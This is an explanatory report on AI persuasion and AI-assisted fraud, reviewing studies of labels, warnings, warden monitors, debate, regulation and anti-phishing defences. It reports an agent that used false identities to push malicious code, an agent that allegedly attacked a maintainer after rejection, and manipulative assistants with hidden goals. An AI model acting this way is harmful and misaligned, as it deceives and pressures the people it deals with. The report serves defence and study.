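*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling people that a message comes from an AI makes them more sceptical. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote it, others saw one saying that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label.

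The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Compared with no label, it could plausibly have reduced the effect by at most 1.7 points, or about 18%.

Some earlier research suggested that labels work. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. Both results can be right, because someone may rate an argument as unpersuasive and still change their mind after reading it.

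Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which few people had firm opinions, and they called the AI an "expert", which may have made its label more flattering than a real one would be. They also tested single messages, not conversations. But labels have also failed in a more interactive setting. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that an AI was steering them towards sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the effect of the steering.

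Labels can still help when the deception is about who is speaking. If the retired teacher learned that "Daniel" was an AI system, she would know he wasn't the investment adviser he claimed to be, but the gang does not intend to label him.

### A warning before the conversation

Unlike a label, a warning can explain what an AI might be trying to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments that tested a warning in live conversations with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a model about politics, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that people can instruct AI systems to persuade or manipulate, and that these systems may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (plausible range 37% to 59%).

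That percentage makes the protection look larger than the results in points do. Without a warning, opinions moved by 8.4 points on average, and half of that would be about 4 points. But when Orchinik and Rand combined their results in points, the warning reduced the change by only 2.1, or about a quarter of 8.4. Averaging percentages gives a different answer from averaging points because opinions moved by very different amounts across experiments and topics. A safer estimate is that the warning removed between a quarter and a half of the change.

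Telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference beyond the general warning. This is useful because a platform often won't know what an operator has told a model to do. The warning also didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

However, participants read the warning just before the conversation, when they were most likely to remember it. Some may also have reported smaller changes because they didn't want to look gullible after being told about manipulation. The study has not yet gone through peer review, and Orchinik and Rand didn't test the warning on conversations that correct false beliefs. If it also halved the 16.5-point fall in conspiracy beliefs that GPT-4 produced, those beliefs would fall by only about 8 points.

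Inoculation, or "prebunking", teaches people to recognise specific manipulative tactics. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments in which it helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. In another set of five studies, it helped people spot emotional manipulation, but they got better at telling true from false information only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts, headlines or games rather than conversations.

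### A warning during the conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings given before and during live AI conversations. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an assistant that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or slipped in something they hadn't asked for. A separate program, shown as a cartoon dog, told some participants about these tactics beforehand and alerted others when it detected one.

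Without help, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Alerts during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%. Asking participants to write a response to each alert didn't reduce it further, and a briefing before the conversation had no significant effect.

The failed briefing doesn't contradict Orchinik and Rand's result. The briefing experiment had only about 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its participants also had to find occasional manipulation among a lot of real help, whereas the political chatbots tried to persuade people throughout.

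Even the people who resisted manipulation rarely recognised it. Four in five participants never marked a reply as manipulative, and those who received the successful alerts were no better at spotting manipulation than the rest. Flattery was the hardest to spot. Participants marked it 4% of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77% of the time. A defence that relies on people reporting manipulation would therefore miss most of it.

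*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second AI, called a "warden", that reads the whole conversation and privately advises the user when it detects possible manipulation, but can't block anything. In an experiment, 120 people made decisions such as whom to hire or which fund to buy, with help from an AI assistant that sometimes had a hidden goal. Assistants with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one.

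The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator, which is encouraging because defenders may not have the best model available. In simulated conversations between AI systems, even wardens much weaker than the manipulator reduced its success by 21 points on average.

But wardens also made people suspicious of honest assistants, whose success fell by 8.6 points. If q is the share of assistants that are manipulative, and a good decision lost is as bad as a manipulated one, the warden breaks even when

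q × 35.0 = (1 − q) × 8.6

which gives q ≈ 20%. If fewer than one assistant in five is manipulative, a warden that watches every conversation would do more harm than good by this measure. If a manipulated decision is ten times as costly, the break-even share falls to about 2.4%. It therefore makes more sense to use a warden when somebody is about to send their savings to a stranger than when they are choosing a restaurant. Some of the 8.6 points may not be a real cost, either. When the warden made people wary of sharing a folder with an honest assistant, they usually offered it the specific files it needed instead.

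### Checking the facts

A fact-checking assistant has the narrower job of looking for false claims instead of manipulation. Suppose a persuader makes 37 claims, as the AI systems did against the debaters, and seven are false. A checker that is right 90% of the time would flag about six of the false claims and three of the 30 true ones, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

If the listener ignored all nine flagged claims, 28 would remain. In the contest with the debaters, each doubling of the number of claims added about 2.6 points, so ignoring nine would make the AI only about 1 point less persuasive. Flags might reduce persuasion more by making the listener distrust the speaker, as happened when quiz participants caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer. Checkers are still useful because they can stop people from learning false things, even if they change their minds anyway. But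 Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a mistaken checker steered people away from accurate information.

### Waiting a day

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days while they investigate possible fraud.

The wait itself probably does little to weaken persuasion. In the levers study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect had faded at a constant rate, 97% of it would have remained after one day. It may fade faster at first, but the larger benefit probably comes from the checking people do in the meantime. If the retired teacher spends the day talking only to Daniel, he can use that time to reassure her.

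When a campaign tries to persuade voters months before an election, the gap already acts as a waiting period, but the campaign can avoid it by starting its conversations the day before the vote.

### When both sides have the same AI

A warden advises the listener privately. Society could also rely on rival advocates with equally capable AI to answer each other's arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap AI could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents.

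It is less clear that the truth would gain. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that it can. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story decided which was right. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

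In those debates, unlike in most political arguments, each question had a right answer, the judge heard both sides, and an automatic tool checked whether quotations came from the story. Debate seems to help less without such features. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used AI judges and found mixed results on tasks where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

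The number of claims seems to matter more for persuasion than their accuracy, so two opposing AI systems that made equally many might cancel each other out even if one relied on falsehoods. For the truth to have an advantage, the truthful system has to expose those falsehoods and the listener has to hear it. A voter who talks only to one party's chatbot doesn't benefit from the other party having an equally good one.

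### What the law forbids and requires

The main European law is the EU's AI Act. Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They postponed its rules for high-risk systems but left in place the ban on manipulation and the duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI.

| Law | Main rule | Applies from |
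|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots must tell people that they are AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
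| New York's companion law | Companion chatbots must tell users that they aren't human at the start and every three hours, and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots must say that they are AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for suicidal users | 1 January 2026 |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI manipulation only under certain conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit a weakness such as age, disability or poverty. It must also materially distort someone's behaviour. For manipulative techniques, this means impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban can be fined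 up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A fraud like Daniel's would probably meet these conditions, although the gang is already breaking older fraud laws. A chatbot that used true but selectively chosen facts to shift a million voters by 2 points each probably wouldn't meet them. Experiments give regulators only limited help in deciding such cases because researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues explain.

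The disclosure duties are easier to enforce because a regulator can check whether a notice appears. But based on evidence from Gallegos and colleagues, a notice telling people that they are dealing with an AI may do little to reduce persuasion.

The two state laws concern chatbots that act as friends or partners. California's also requires that users the company knows are children be reminded every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000. Neither law would cover a typical campaign chatbot, but an older California law forbids people to hide that a bot is a bot in order to deceive someone into buying something or to influence their vote.

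### No patch for the listener

A software company can write a patch once and copy it to every machine, but nobody can improve people's judgement that way. Developers can, however, change the models they host themselves for every user at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering ChatGPT update.

If Orchinik and Rand's warning reached 30% of the people a campaign talked to and halved its effect on them, the average effect would fall by only 15%. By contrast, when hosting companies managed PHP for their customers, 96% of the sites reported having the October fix within two days. A patch also keeps working until somebody removes it, whereas people learn to ignore warnings they see repeatedly. Changing how a warning looks can slow this, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, but someone has to keep changing it.

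Teaching people to resist persuasion might make them reject good advice too, whereas a good software patch leaves the rest of the program working. For example, a patient who had learned to distrust every confident explanation might ignore a doctor's advice.

Differences between people offer some protection that identical software lacks. An exploit that works on one unpatched server will often work on thousands of identical ones, but an AI system that persuades one listener may have little effect on another, as happened in the experiment by Moore and colleagues.

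## Deceiving people to get into systems

An AI system that fools only a few of the people it contacts can still get an attacker into a company, because the attacker may need just one employee who can reset a password, approve a payment or publish software. Such employees are one layer of the company's technical defences. The experiments on political persuasion are a poor guide to how often this deception works, because they test attempts to change opinions, while an attacker usually poses as someone the victim already trusts and asks for one quick action.

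### Messages, voices, help desks and maintainers

Phishing means sending a message that appears to come from a trusted sender to get the recipient to open a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. For example, a message to the dental group's receptionist might name the booking program and mention that the technician is on holiday.

Cloned voices and faked video calls make impersonation more convincing. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of his chief financial officer and several colleagues. Barrington, Cooper and Farid reported in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

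An attacker can also pose as the employee, call the help desk to say he has lost his phone, and ask for a new password. In a July 2025 lawsuit, the manufacturer Clorox alleged that during a 2023 attack, a contractor's help desk gave a caller passwords without checking who he was. Clorox put the damage at $380 million. The contractor disputes the blame. The alleged method did not require AI.

Volunteer maintainers are attractive targets because they decide whose code goes into software that thousands of companies use. In a case discovered in March 2024, someone spent more than two years earning the trust of the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool, while other accounts complained that the maintainer was too slow. After becoming a co-maintainer, this person added a backdoor.

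AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which an agent, with its misuse filters off, used false identities to pressure a real maintainer to accept malicious code. Human review stopped the attack when a student spotted the code and warned the maintainer, who rejected it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

Refusing an AI agent's request can lead to personal attacks. Axios reports that an agent allegedly published a blog post disparaging Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting tool Matplotlib, after he turned down its contribution in early 2026.

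### How many people click

The best-known comparison of AI and human phishing, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), is now two years old. It divided 101 people among four kinds of email and counted how many clicked the link.

| Kind of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Tailored by human experts | 54% |
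| Tailored by AI alone | 54% |
| Tailored by AI with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 35% to 72%. The experiment therefore can't show that AI was exactly as good as the experts, but the gap between tailored and generic messages is too large to be due to chance.

Tailored messages worked before AI, too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which reviews earlier research, describes a 2017 experiment in which 37.3% of recipients clicked on a warning about their course registration, compared with 13.3% across all the messages. AI mainly lowers the cost of tailoring, since an attacker no longer needs an expert to research each victim.

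Newer studies don't repeat the comparison with human experts. In 2025, Reuters worked with a researcher to send phishing emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examines AI-written messages with four levels of detail about the recipient's workplace. Its participants knew the messages were simulated and said what they would do, so their answers don't show how many people would actually click. The study's premise is that extra details can also backfire, because a wrong one may expose the lie.

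### What impersonation cost in 2025

The US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026), received reports of $3.5 billion lost to imposter scams in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $3.05 billion in losses that year, or about $123,000 per complaint, from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) collects banks' figures for losses in Britain over the same period.

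| Type of fraud | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Imposter scams, US (FTC) | $3.5 billion |
| Business impersonators, part of the FTC total | nearly $1 billion |
| Government impersonators, part of the FTC total | about $920 million |
| Business email compromise (FBI) | $3.05 billion |
| Government impersonation (FBI) | $798 million |
| Police or bank impersonation, UK | £55.5 million |
| Invoices redirected to a criminal's account, UK | £41.3 million |
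| Other impersonation, UK | £36.9 million |
| Impersonation of a chief executive, UK | £5.6 million |

The two American agencies may count some of the same victims, so we can't add their totals. Many victims never report anything. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation.

Nobody can measure AI's share of these losses. The FBI links 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses to AI, about 4% of all losses reported to it. But according to the trade publication PPC Land, it applies that label only when the person complaining mentions AI. A company that paid a false invoice has no way of knowing whether a language model wrote the email. The label covers $30.3 million of the losses from business email compromise, or 1%.

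SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) treats the $893 million as a minimum. That is probably right, although some complaints may mention AI even though the criminal didn't use it, for example because a scammer advertised an "AI trading robot". UK Finance doesn't divide the losses it reports by whether criminals used AI.

British figures show that losses from impersonation can fall while the technology improves. Losses to scams that redirect a payment from its genuine recipient fell from £160 million in 2024 to £139 million in 2025. That year, the security company BioCatch saw phishing attempts rise by 140% at nine British financial institutions. UK Finance thinks public campaigns and warnings during payment probably explain the fall in police and bank impersonation. Criminals may also have moved to other scams, since losses to dishonest sellers, investment scams, false romances and advance-fee scams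 rose by 35% to £437 million.

### Protections that still work when the lie succeeds

Suppose the dental group has 20 employees and each has an independent 12% chance of clicking on a generic phishing email. The chance that at least one clicks is

1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%

Training that halved the click rate would lower this only to 71%, and training may achieve much less. In a randomised experiment published in 2025, with more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, trained staff failed phishing tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. An office should therefore plan for somebody to believe the message.

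A passkey protects an employee even if a false login page fools her. When she sets one up, her device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that website alone. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays on her device or in her password manager. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, and her device signs it only if the browser confirms that she is on the genuine site. A copy of the page at another address gets no usable signature, however real it looks. She also has no code to read out over the phone. UK Finance reports that criminals commonly talk bank customers into revealing their one-time passcodes.

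In July 2022, attackers sent at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, the network provider, a link to a false login page, and three of them typed in their passwords. The attackers still couldn't log in, because each account also required a physical security key that works on the same principle as a passkey. One incident is limited evidence, but the protection doesn't depend on how well a human or an AI writes the message.

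Passkeys don't stop an employee from being tricked into making a payment herself. To guard against this, a company can require her to check any unusual request by phoning the person who appears to have made it, on a number the company had on file before the request arrived. This makes a cloned voice much less useful, because the call goes to the real person's phone and not the attacker's.

With two-person approval, a deceived employee can't complete a payment or publish a software release alone. Suppose each approver would pass one fraudulent payment in five. If they judge independently, both will pass the same fraudulent payment 4% of the time. If the second approves four payments in five without checking them, the figure rises to about 17%. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, after the incident at AISI, specialists warned against approval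 processes that rely on one person's judgement. For software, both approvers have to be people the project already knows, because an attacker could otherwise create both accounts.

A spending limit reduces the loss when other defences fail, though criminals may respond by trying more often. When criminals used stolen card details remotely, the average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. UK Finance credits stronger checks on online card purchases, including passcodes, with reducing the average. But the number of cases more than doubled, to 3.2 million, so total losses hardly changed.

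### A request for €48,000

A bookkeeper at a dental group receives an email from the company supplying its new X-ray machine. The email contains the right invoice number, a request to pay €48,000 to a new bank account, and a link to a page with the details. The sender's address is genuine because a criminal has taken over the supplier's email account. An hour later, she gets a call in the voice of the group's owner, saying the machine won't arrive unless she pays today, and she believes both the email and the call.

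The link opens a copy of the group's login page. Her passkey doesn't work there, so the criminal doesn't get into her email. She assumes the page is broken and carries on with the payment.

The group's rules require her to confirm any change of bank details by phone. She calls the supplier on the number in the contract she filed in March, and the supplier tells her that its account hasn't changed, so the fraud fails.

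If she is in a hurry and skips the call, her bank may warn her that the name on the account doesn't match the supplier's. The practice manager must also approve the payment on their own device, which shows that the account is new and that nobody has recorded a call-back. If the manager approves it anyway, the bank limits the first payment to a new account to €2,000 that day, which gives the real owner time to notice.

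**Assumptions:** the bookkeeper skips the call 10% of the time, and the manager then approves 20% of the payments that reach her. The average loss from such a request is

0.1 × 0.2 × €2,000 = €40

Without these protections, the group would have lost €48,000. If the manager approves whatever the bookkeeper sends her, the average loss rises to €200. Without the limit, it would be €960 even with a careful manager. The protections require a few minutes on the phone for every change of bank details, and genuine suppliers sometimes wait longer for their money.

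### An AI system that checks the request

AI can also look for signs of fraud before a payment goes through. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview "helped to detect and prevent" a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer at a bank taking part in Project Glasswing. The criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Anthropic is describing its own model, and it doesn't explain what the model noticed or whether the bank's ordinary checks would have stopped the transfer.

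An AI checker can compare every request with years of earlier payments, and it doesn't get tired. But how well it works may depend heavily on its standing instructions. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), AI agents that screened email failed more than 97% of the time under the worst instructions tested, compared with about 9–20% for people in other phishing simulations. The researchers searched for instructions that would make the agents fail, so 97% isn't a typical rate. The result is still a good reason to let an AI checker hold a payment but not release one by itself.

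### Lost phones, new suppliers and tired approvers

Account recovery can undo the protection of a passkey. An employee who loses her phone needs another way to log in, and if the help desk restores access to anyone who sounds like her and knows her birthday, an attacker can get in by impersonating her. An organisation could give each employee a spare security key or require her to collect a new login in person, but both are harder for staff who work far from the office.

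Phone companies face the same problem. In a SIM swap, a criminal typically persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to his own SIM card, so a call-back reaches him instead. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million.

A call-back also doesn't work for a new supplier, because the only number on file may be the one the swindler provided. The bookkeeper can look for an independent number or ask another customer, but a patient swindler can set up a real company with a real office line. The bank's name check won't help either if the account belongs to the company she means to pay. UK Finance acknowledges that victims of investment scams are likely to proceed despite warnings when they believe the recipient is genuine. The retired teacher is therefore exposed, because "Daniel" can give her an account in the name of the firm he claims to represent.

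Two-person approval of payments fails if the approvers work together, or if one can log in as the other. Auditors may catch this, but usually only after the money has gone.

Exhaustion is probably a more common problem than collusion. A manager who approves 60 payments a day will stop reading them, and the XZ Utils maintainer accepted help partly because he was worn out. Many small software projects have only one maintainer, so nobody else can give a second approval. Attackers could make this worse by using AI to send companies and volunteers many more plausible requests. The dental group can at least ask its manager to approve only payments that involve new accounts, changed bank details or unusually large sums, which might leave her three a day to read properly.
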